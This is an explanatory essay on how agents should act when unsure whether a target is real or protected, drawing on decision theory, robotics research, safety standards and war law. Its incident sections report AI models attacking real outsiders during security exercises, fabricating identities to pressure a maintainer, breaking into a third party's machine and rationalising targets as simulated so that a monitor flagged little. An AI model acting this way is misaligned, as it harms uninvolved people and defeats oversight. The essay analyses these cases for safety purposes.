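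Any agent would benefit from answering "Who authorised this, and for which system?" before touching something it knows to be real. The answer must name a person or a document, and Opus 4.7 had neither. A model that is already at work is inclined to say yes if it only asks itself "Am I authorised?"

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, its answers gave an average probability of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. That 25% should also have stopped the model, because attacking at that probability makes sense only if harming an unconnected company is less than three times as bad as failing to find the flag.

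### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. Unlike in Anthropic's test, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so a false statement about the network cannot explain what they did.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

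In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The test setup contributed to this. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to think the exercise had no permitted solution, and AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed. In August, AISI said it could not yet tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

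Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a belief that these people were not real explained the attack. They added statements to the summary the model used to track its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated results, or asked it about the maintainer.

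After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. That is a large improvement but still a poor result for such an explicit order. Operators would normally give such an order directly rather than in a summary of past work, where a model may give it less weight.

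Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked when, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it too often noticed that the situation was simulated. In separate simulations, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

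Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants and keep the same kind of file. If human and AI maintainers are equally likely to have the file, finding it should not change the probability that the maintainer is an AI.

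The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. Every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that merely reasoned badly would sometimes make invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, so this is some of the best evidence of bias. However, the researchers already knew the maintainer was real, so they may have been quicker to spot bad arguments for the false conclusion.

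Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Requiring stronger proof to remove protection

An agent should need much stronger evidence to conclude that a company is fictional than to conclude that it might be real. Suppose harming a real company is 1,000 times as bad as correctly continuing the exercise is good. The action threshold is then about 0.1%, meaning that the agent should stop if the chance that the company is real is higher than that. An agent that starts at 10% should continue only after seeing evidence at least 111 times as likely if the company is fictional as if it is real. An agent that starts at 0.05% should stop after seeing evidence only about twice as likely if the company is real as if it is fictional.

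The inequality should affect the agent's decision but not how it weighs evidence. The agent should estimate the probability that a company is real as accurately as it can, then hold back if that probability exceeds a low threshold. If it also discounts every sign that the company is fictional, it counts the inequality twice and will hold back too often.

The strength of a claim as evidence also depends on who makes it. Suppose 1% of the targets an agent meets are real. Honest operators describe every fictional target as fictional, but also 5% of the real ones by mistake. If such an operator says a target is fictional, the agent should lower its estimate of the chance that the target is real from 1% to about 0.05%, which is just below the threshold. If an attacker says this about every target, the estimate should stay at 1% and the agent should not act. An agent that doesn't know who made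 the claim should not rely on it.

Good proof would therefore identify the particular system and come from a source that neither an outsider nor the agent can alter. A list of permitted addresses, kept by the operator outside the agent's reach, meets both conditions. The statement "You are in a simulation" fails the first because it covers anything the agent finds.

The agent's own account is especially weak evidence that a target is not real, and it can mislead others. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor, a second model that looks for dangerous conduct after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A checker should look at the evidence for a claim of unreality before reading the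 agent's argument.

Operators can also avoid making the claim. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the statement about access is false and may lead a model to infer that everything it can reach is fake. The instruction still applies, and the model can follow it without deciding what is real. An instruction that lists the permitted targets also works this way, because every other system is off limits whether or not it is real.

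False claims of protection can block useful work. If an agent must stop at any label reading "production", it will also stop at out-of-date labels. Suppose 500 databases in a batch of 10,000 scratch databases carry old labels, and clearing each one would save $20. Obeying the labels then costs $10,000 per batch. If deleting a live database costs $200,000, obeying them is worthwhile if it prevents more than one such deletion per 20 batches. If a tested backup cuts the damage to $2,000, it would have to prevent more than five deletions per batch. The rule to obey labels should therefore be weaker where mistakes are cheap to reverse.

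People can also deliberately make false claims that something is protected. Someone whose malicious software is running on a hospital's network could label it a live medical system to keep a defensive agent from removing it. If the agent holds back, the software keeps doing harm. The agent has to compare that harm with the harm of shutting down a real medical system, and a rule that always favours the claim would be wrong whenever the software is the greater danger.

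One compromise is to let a weak claim of protection pause an action but not block it permanently. The agent leaves the database alone and asks its owner, who can confirm the label or remove it. A false claim then causes only a short delay, at least while such claims are rare. But someone who wants to obstruct an agent could make hundreds of them, and an owner who has just dismissed 500 old labels may also dismiss a correct one.

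## Looking again, asking, holding and refusing

An owner who gets hundreds of questions will answer some carelessly, so an agent should ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Asking is one form of abstention, which means withholding an action because the agent doesn't know enough. An agent can also hold (wait for more information) or refuse.

### When a question is worth asking

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow devised a simple rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for misreading a character and d for passing it to a person. If the machine's best guess has probability m of being right, the average penalty for guessing is 1 − m, so the machine should pass the character on whenever 1 − m is greater than d. If d is 0.1, the machine should guess only when it is at least 90% sure.

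Chow's rule in this form treats all mistakes alike. For protected things, let B again be the gain from acting on an unprotected thing, H the harm from acting on a protected one, and p the probability of protection. Suppose asking costs q and always gets the right answer. The agent then acts only when the thing is unprotected, so asking is worth (1 − p)B − q. Acting without asking is worth (1 − p)B − pH, and holding back is worth 0. Provided that q is small enough, the agent should therefore

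- act without asking if p is below q/H,
- ask if p is between q/H and 1 − q/B,
- hold back without asking if p is above 1 − q/B.

The value of information is how much an answer improves the expected result, before subtracting what is lost by getting it. Here it is the smaller of pH and (1 − p)B. The agent should ask when this value exceeds q.

In the earlier example, clearing a scratch database saves $20 and deleting a live one costs $200,000. With no one to ask, the agent could delete the database if the chance that it is live was below about 0.01%. If asking takes up $1 of the owner's time, the agent should delete without asking only if that chance is below 0.0005%, and leave the database alone without asking only if it is above 95%. An answer can't be worth more than the $20 that clearing a scratch database saves. If finding out would take a $50 meeting, the agent should skip the meeting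 and use the 0.01% threshold.

The answer also has to be reliable. Suppose the owner wrongly approves deleting 1% of live databases but never mistakes a scratch copy for a live one. Asking is then worth (1 − p)B − 0.01pH − q, and it beats holding back only if the probability that the database is live is below about 0.9%, rather than 95%. Above that, a "yes" from this owner isn't strong enough evidence to justify the deletion, so the agent should find a better source or leave the database alone.

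### Execute, ask or refuse

Derner's CATWAY, the software that applies a table of penalties to robot instructions, sorts each instruction into one of four categories. A clear instruction has one permitted and feasible meaning. An ambiguous one has several, an infeasible one needs something the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no right to give it. Derner did not measure the penalties, which express a preference.

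| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Execute** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| **Ask** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is clear with probability c and otherwise unsafe, and the robot can only execute or refuse it. The average penalty is 20(1 − c) for executing and 4c for refusing, so executing has the lower average penalty when c is above 5/6, or about 83%.

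Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, so its expected loss is c + 2(1 − c). Once the robot may ask, it should execute only when 20(1 − c) is less than this, which requires c to be above 18/19, or about 95%. It should refuse only when c is below 2/5, or 40%. Between these thresholds it should ask, so asking replaces some executions and some refusals.

Asking about an unsafe instruction carries an expected penalty of 2. The question itself adds 1, and because the robot gives in to one insistent person in 20, the penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction adds another 20/20, or 1. If that penalty rises from 20 to 100 and the rest of the table stays the same, the robot has to be about 99% sure an instruction is safe before it executes. It refuses no more often than before, and asks in the cases where it no longer executes.

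To estimate the probabilities, Derner had a language model choose among the four conditions ten times and then, in one more answer, rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. Derner combined the ten choices and three ratings using a statistical formula fitted on 432 household instructions and left unchanged for all the tests. The tests used three small models, each with and without a reasoning step.

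On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons against a prompt that stated the penalties, a prompt that simply asked for a decision and an unguarded agent. It was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons with a factory arm and a delivery robot, and in 10 of 18 with another team's smart-home instructions. In each of these new settings, its advantage over the prompt that stated the penalties was significant in only two of six comparisons. That prompt also needs only one answer from the model, compared with eleven for CATWAY.

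CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, although with so few examples the true rate could still be about 2%. But it immediately executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. The people in these tests gave scripted replies and no robot moved, so the results don't show how well real users answer a robot's questions.

### Why a unanimous vote can mislead

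Ten identical answers from the same model are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can all share the same misreading. Without its reasoning step, Google's Gemma 4 voted unanimously on 98% of the instructions that Derner used for fitting. In the household test, it unanimously called 199 instructions clear, but 38 of them (19%) were not clear according to the labels, which are sometimes debatable. For the factory arm and the delivery robot, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right. The votes looked the same in both settings, so it was impossible to tell from the votes alone how far to trust them.

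Derner also tested a version that used only the votes. It had to reserve some probability for the conditions that received no votes. Under the penalties above, it would execute after a unanimous "clear" vote only if it reserved less than about 3.6% for each of the other three conditions. Fitting on the household data put two of the six model set-ups above this limit, and they never executed a clear instruction in any test. With Gemma 4 and the new robots, this version lost 0.27 per instruction by asking needless questions, while the simple prompt lost 0.09. Adding the ratings largely solved the problem, because they vary even when the votes don't.

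### KnowNo and prediction sets

An earlier system, KnowNo, decides when to ask without using penalties. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced it for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several actions and scores each one, and KnowNo discards those that score below a cut-off. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

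KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, which uses past tasks with known answers in much the same way as SafeCommit. If new tasks resemble the old ones, then

P(the right action is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is a chosen error rate, such as 5%. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, which made the method attractive for language models.

The guarantee does not account for how much harm a wrong action does, and it is an average over all tasks. If 2% of instructions were dangerous, a robot could discard the right response to all of them and still keep the right action in 95% of tasks. Derner adds that the guarantee does not carry over to a new setting, and that KnowNo has no separate option to refuse.

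These gaps mattered less in Derner's tests than one might expect. A rule modelled on KnowNo lost 0.40 per household instruction, compared with 0.28 for CATWAY, but the two did about equally well with the new robots and the smart-home instructions. The KnowNo-style rule also executed no unsafe instructions.

### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Most learning programs improve by trying things and seeing what happens, which is unacceptable when one mistake could be permanent. An agent that can learn only this way can't tell whether an untried action will turn out very well or disastrously until it tries it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine what changes if the agent can ask a mentor what to do.

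In their model, the agent faces T situations in turn and either acts or asks. Let μₜ be the probability of getting through situation t without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. As T grows, a good agent's regret and the share of situations in which it asks should both shrink to zero.

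The agent never observes these probabilities, so it has to generalise from the mentor's answers. The paper assumes that advice for one situation x′ is nearly as good in a similar situation x. If m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the possible situations fall along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and the right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. With L equal to 1, each wrong guess adds a risk of at most 1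 in 20,000, but after a million situations the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The result is much better if the mentor's rule comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Under the paper's algorithm, the agent then asks the mentor at random from time to time, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Any remaining mistake therefore happens close to a case where the action was right, so it adds little risk. Regret and the rate of asking both shrink to zero.

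But they may shrink very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on the number of questions over T situations grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), and the limit on regret shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 1). If we leave out constants and logarithms, an agent facing a million situations would ask in at most 10% of them when n is 1, but in up to 72% when n is 10. To bring the limit on regret down to 1%, it would need a million situations when n is 1 and 10⁴² when n is 10. An agent may do better than these upper limits, but describing a camera image takes far more than ten numbers.

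An agent could avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards. Under similar assumptions, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's goes to zero, and the agent again needs to ask less and less often. The mentor's reward is what it would earn by following its own path from the same starting point, so an agent that wrecks a car gets no credit for doing as well as possible afterwards, though it would under some older definitions of success.

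*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It keeps the most probable models, enough to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It hands the decision to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

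"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, one possible model matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. No observation can count against this model before the event occurs, so a pessimistic enough agent always takes it into account. Nobody has to tell the agent which events would be catastrophes.

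The drawback is that this also covers good events. The agent would probably not be the first to use a new medicine unless the mentor used it first. The required pessimism can be extreme as well. The guarantee holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/k,

where k is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model in which the event ends all reward. If k is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999999%. The agent must also have included the true model of the world from the start. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could run the agent as defined except with very simple sets of models, and offer it as an ideal to approximate.

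Both approaches are only as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no nearly safe mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

### Choosing when to defer

A practical robot usually has a confidence score instead of a list of possible worlds. Gaus and colleagues give a formula for choosing the cut-off below which it should hand over to a person or a safe fallback:

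average cost = (cost of an error × error rate × share acted on) + (cost of deferring × share deferred).

The error rate here covers only the cases in which the robot acts. The activity-recognition model described earlier was wrong on 36.5% of all its predictions and 19.9% of its most confident tenth. At those rates, acting on every prediction is best if an error is less than about 2.6 times as bad as deferring. Acting on only the most confident tenth is best between about 2.6 and 5 times, and above that the robot should always defer. A cut-off between the most confident tenth and all predictions might do better than any of these three policies.

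The formula helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Gaus and colleagues trained the same model on different amounts of data and found that its confidence reliably indicated errors only above a threshold of accuracy, which was about 33%, 58% and 70% on their three collections of recordings. Below that threshold, a model would often ask when it was right and go ahead when it was wrong.

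Even the better models could hardly detect when a kind of activity was missing from their training. This is a problem for putting the help-seeking theory into practice, because an agent that relies on its confidence score may not recognize an unfamiliar situation. The algorithm in the 2024 paper instead measures distance from earlier cases, but somebody still has to find a measure of distance that works for real situations.

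### Order and timing

An agent should usually try its cheapest useful check first. Suppose looking up which services use a database costs one cent and settles the matter in 80% of cases, while asking the owner costs $1 and always settles it. Looking it up first and asking only if necessary costs 21 cents on average.

An agent can ask less often before steps it can reverse. Suppose a tested backup cuts the damage from deleting a live database from $200,000 to $2,000. The agent can then delete without asking if the probability that the database is live is at most 0.05%, instead of 0.0005%. It therefore makes sense to create and test the backup before deciding whether to ask the owner. The agent should take an irreversible action only after every check that could change the decision.

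Checks can themselves do harm. A heavy query may slow a live database for its customers, and scanning a stranger's server may be unauthorised. In the July 2026 deletion described earlier, the command that wiped the production database had a name that suggested a harmless comparison. Before running a check, an agent should make sure that the check changes nothing and that the agent is allowed to run it.

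Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, used puzzles about time travel to test whether language models notice when looking can do harm. In one, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon's head was loaded onto a van, which had a 30% chance of happening. The model may travel back and load the head itself, but it cannot change anything it has already seen in a record. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head left behind, and then it can no longer fix the problem. Looking therefore cuts the model's chance of success from 100% to 30%.

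In 30 puzzles with such a trap, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful record in 28% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and DeepSeek Flash in only 4%. Haiku and Luna almost never attempted a change after seeing a record that blocked it, so they seem to have understood the rule but failed to apply it before looking. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences.

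A general reminder in the rules removed between a third and a half of these mistakes. Repeating the reminder beside every record cut them to 6% or less for the same three models, which still read nearly all the records they needed. In Anthropic's replays, too, reminders worked best right before an action. Zhang's puzzles are artificial, and reminders did not help the older GPT-4o-mini, but attaching a warning to each risky tool is easy enough to be worth trying.

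Waiting can itself cause harm, as the example of the child 25 metres ahead of a car showed. The machine's behaviour while it waits also matters. In the simulation by Gaus and colleagues, the robot normally waited safely when it was unsure. When they made it drive straight ahead instead, collisions rose substantially.

### A way to end the task

An agent may keep going because it has no acceptable way to stop. Anthropic reports that when the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, the command failed. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it explored the network and broke into an outside party's machine.

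Anthropic replayed the exercise in which the internal research model's assigned target had shut down partway through, this time giving the model a working way to quit. New instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty, by giving a valid reason, if a fault had made the task impossible. In every replay, the model took this option within four turns of losing its target. When replays began later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of them.

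Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model was somewhat reluctant to attack systems that might be real. The first result is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because the instructions described almost exactly what had just happened and the model may have just followed them. The 40% figure is more relevant to cases where an agent is unsure about a target, and it shows that providing an exit is not enough on its own. An exit also seems to work better before the agent has found another way to continue.

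Letting an agent quit freely can encourage it to abandon work it could have finished. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 argued its way around a constraint, and in nearly 19% of these it invented an excuse to give up. The tested exit required a reason, which at least gives the operator something to check.

### The limits of human approval

In the theories above, the mentor says what to do. Most software instead shows a person the agent's proposed action and waits for a yes or no, which is harder for the person. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have chosen it themselves. When Mythos 5 set out to publish its malicious package, one of its early steps was to register an email account, and a person asked to approve only that step might well have agreed.

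The request also has to include the information a person needs to decide. At PocketOS, the agent used only a code to identify the volume it deleted. A person shown that code and a button marked "approve" would have known no more than the agent did. In a useful request, the agent would say which system the action affects, who depends on that system, whether anyone can undo the action and what the agent has not been able to check.

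A reviewer who gets many harmless requests may also start approving them without reading, much as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Spending just ten seconds on each would take the reviewer 33 minutes a day. If the agent settled the routine cases with safe probes and asked only ten questions a day, the reviewer could spend more than three minutes on each in the same time. About one in 50 would then be dangerous, provided the probes did not wrongly clear any dangerous cases.

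Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it. A rising rate may mean that the robot asks too much, or that people have stopped reading the questions. An operator could check whether people are still reading by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reviewer ought to reject.

### Automatic checks

Automatic checks can reduce how many decisions a person has to make. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless the user has already allowed that kind of action. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. After three denials in a row, the software prompts the user to approve or deny the action.

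Anthropic applied this classifier to the records of three of its incidents, none of which had used it at the time.

| Model in the incident | Actions denied | What the model did after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which the classifier denied again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information |
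| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped the harm in the first two incidents but not reliably in the third. The figures in the last column come from a limited number of replays. The research model's figure may be low because the classifier has instructions not to block the intended activities of a security exercise, and the attack looked unusually like one.

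How soon the three-denial rule triggers a question to the user depends heavily on these rates. If denials were independent, it would take about seven actions on average for Mythos 5 and about 11 for Opus 4.7. The research model would need about 3,100, more than twice as many as it took in its whole run. Denials probably cluster around the most suspicious steps, so a question might come sooner.

These percentages come only from records of known misconduct, so they don't show how often auto mode blocks harmless work. Anthropic's classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for misuse in cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents near the start, while reading the instructions, but only because they block offensive security exercises in general, including harmless ones. Anthropic leaves both auto mode and these classifiers out of its security tests because they flag so much of the work.

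## What to assume when the doubt remains

Checking does not always resolve the doubt. The owner of a database may not reply, a second camera image may be as blurred as the first, or a car may have no time to take another. A conservative default settles such cases in advance by having the agent assume that the doubtful thing is protected. Setting the default beforehand also helps when the agent's judgement is unreliable, as when Mythos 5 lowered a probability to fit what it had already decided to do.

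A default has to specify what triggers it, what the agent does next, what evidence ends it and who bears the burden if the thing turns out to be unprotected. An instruction to "be careful when unsure" specifies none of these.

| Default | Trigger | What happens next | What lifts it | Who pays for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain on a machine | Anything breaks a beam | The machine stops | The beams are clear and, where needed, someone presses reset | The factory, in lost production |
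| Civilian presumption in war | Doubt about whether a person or building is civilian | Forces hold their attack | Information that the target is military | The attacking side |
| ChatGPT's age default | Signs that a user may be under 18, or too little information | ChatGPT applies its teenage settings | Proof of age | The adult user |
| Anthropic's guidance for Claude agents | A destructive action, or a suspicion that the situation is unreal | Claude pauses, or considers the stakes as if it were real | Confirmation from a person | The user who has to wait |

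Treating doubtful things as protected by default is worthwhile only if enough of them are protected. Suppose a coding agent meets 10,000 databases it can't identify, of which 20 are live, and deleting a live one does 1,000 times as much harm as deleting a scratch copy does good. Leaving them all alone gives up 9,980 units of benefit but prevents 20,000 units of harm. If tested backups cut the harm to 100 units per live database, the same default prevents only 2,000 units of harm, which is less than the benefit it gives up.

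### Light curtains and muting

A light curtain is a row of infrared beams across the opening of a dangerous machine, such as a press. The machine stops when anything breaks a beam, whether a hand or a falling rag, so stopping doesn't depend on identifying a person. The machine also stops if the curtain loses power or detects a fault in itself.

Machines take time to stop, so the curtain has to stand some distance from the danger. ISO 13855, an international standard revised in 2024, bases the minimum distance on

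S = K × T + D.

K is how fast a person approaches, T is the total time from the broken beam until the machine is still, and D is how far a hand can get past the beams before the curtain detects it. Some machines need a further allowance. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a D of 0.13 metres, the distance is 0.61 metres. If worn brakes raise the stopping time to 0.5 seconds, it becomes 0.93 metres. A curtain left at 0.61 metres would still trigger, but a person could reach the moving parts before they stopped.

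Clear beams on a light curtain don't always mean that the danger has passed. If the gap behind the curtain is large enough to stand in, someone can walk through the beams and stay inside undetected. The usual remedy is a reset button outside the danger area, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside.

A light curtain that stops for everything would keep interrupting a conveyor that carries pallets in and out all day. Muting prevents this by briefly switching off the curtain's protection when sensors recognise a known load. IEC 62046, the standard on using such devices, calls for more than one independent signal, so that a single faulty sensor can't start muting. In a common layout, two sensor beams cross just behind the curtain. A pallet is long enough to block both at once, while a person walking in would normally break the curtain first. A timer ends the muting if the pallet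 takes too long to pass.

Muting thus applies the rule of unequal proof in hardware, since any object triggers protection but only a particular pattern lifts it. However, once the pattern identifies a pallet, anything that comes with the pallet can also get through. A 1.2-metre pallet in a 1.8-metre opening leaves 30 centimetres on each side, or up to 60 on one side if it is off centre, enough for a person to walk in beside it. Designers can narrow the opening or add swinging doors at the sides that stop the machine when somebody pushes them.

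Workers can also defeat muting by taping over the sensors so that they always signal a pallet. This is tempting because operators lose time whenever the machine stops. After a jam, an operator may have to hold down an override to drive the pallet out, and for those few seconds the only protection is the operator's view of the opening.

### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, sets defaults for soldiers who are in doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person counts as a civilian if it is unclear whether they are one. Article 52(3) covers buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using such a building for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not.

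Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for it to apply. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia instead asked whether a reasonable person in the attacker's position could have believed that the target was a combatant. If a commander is 80% sure that a man is a fighter, the man counts as a civilian under a literal reading of Article 50(1), but the tribunal's test might allow the attack.

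The United States has not ratified the treaty, so for Americans the argument is about customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), part of a series on a West Point military-law site, recounts that the Defense Department's 2015 Law of War Manual quoted both articles and then denied that custom contains any such presumption. Another post in the series, Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, calls the later presumption a misnomer and quotes the old manual's concern that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians, because fighters could exploit the rule by posing as civilians. Malicious software labelled as a hospital system presents the same difficulty, except that in war real civilians suffer if soldiers stop believing the label.

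In July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military targets. The department also added a section on checking targets before an attack, while affirming that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

Military lawyers disliked the lack of a threshold for overcoming the presumption. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who had advised commanders objects that targeting almost always involves doubt, and that a lawyer can't say how much certainty is enough to overcome the presumption. Every military practitioner the writer had consulted reacted unfavourably. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also thinks the changes leave confusion about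 how to apply them.

The objection is right that the new rule gives no number, but it overstates how strict the rule is. A commander doesn't have to eliminate every doubt, because contrary information can overcome the presumption. The more serious problem is that the presumption would have little effect if any contrary information could overcome it. It would still matter where there is no information at all, because the attacker would have to find some before striking.

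### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, lists at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils.

There is little doubt that the United States carried out the attack. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that preliminary findings of the US military's own investigation held the United States responsible and suggested that outdated targeting data had led to the mistake. By June, according to Airwars, the US had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

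The published explanations of the error rest mostly on unnamed officials. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says that the site had changed but its intelligence record had not been updated. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon could confirm or correct these accounts, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the midterm elections. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says they were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

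The role of AI is also in dispute. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Both could be true, and a person who approves a recommendation based on an old record may add no check.

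In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is not the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, says the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. Officers can deliberately aim at a building that they wrongly believe soldiers are using, so this conclusion is consistent with the reports about old intelligence.

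A mistaken belief does not settle whether the attack was lawful. Human Rights Watch points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is hard to judge how much verification was feasible.

The pace of the campaign made checking harder. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each target's record had a 99% chance of being right, about ten records would still have been wrong. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that officers have very little time to review each target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged".

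### Guessing a user's age

Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as how long the account has existed, the hours when the person is active and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that when the company isn't confident about someone's age, or lacks information, it defaults to the safer settings. These reduce exposure to material such as graphic violence and sexual role play.

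An adult wrongly placed in the teenage group can appeal. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the account stays active and the user receives a prompt to verify their age. Proof of being 18 or over removes the teenage settings. Persona, an outside firm, checks the user's age and may require an official identity document or a video selfie. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults object less to the extra step than to being misjudged and having to hand over more personal details. Anyone who won't verify their age stays in the teenage version.

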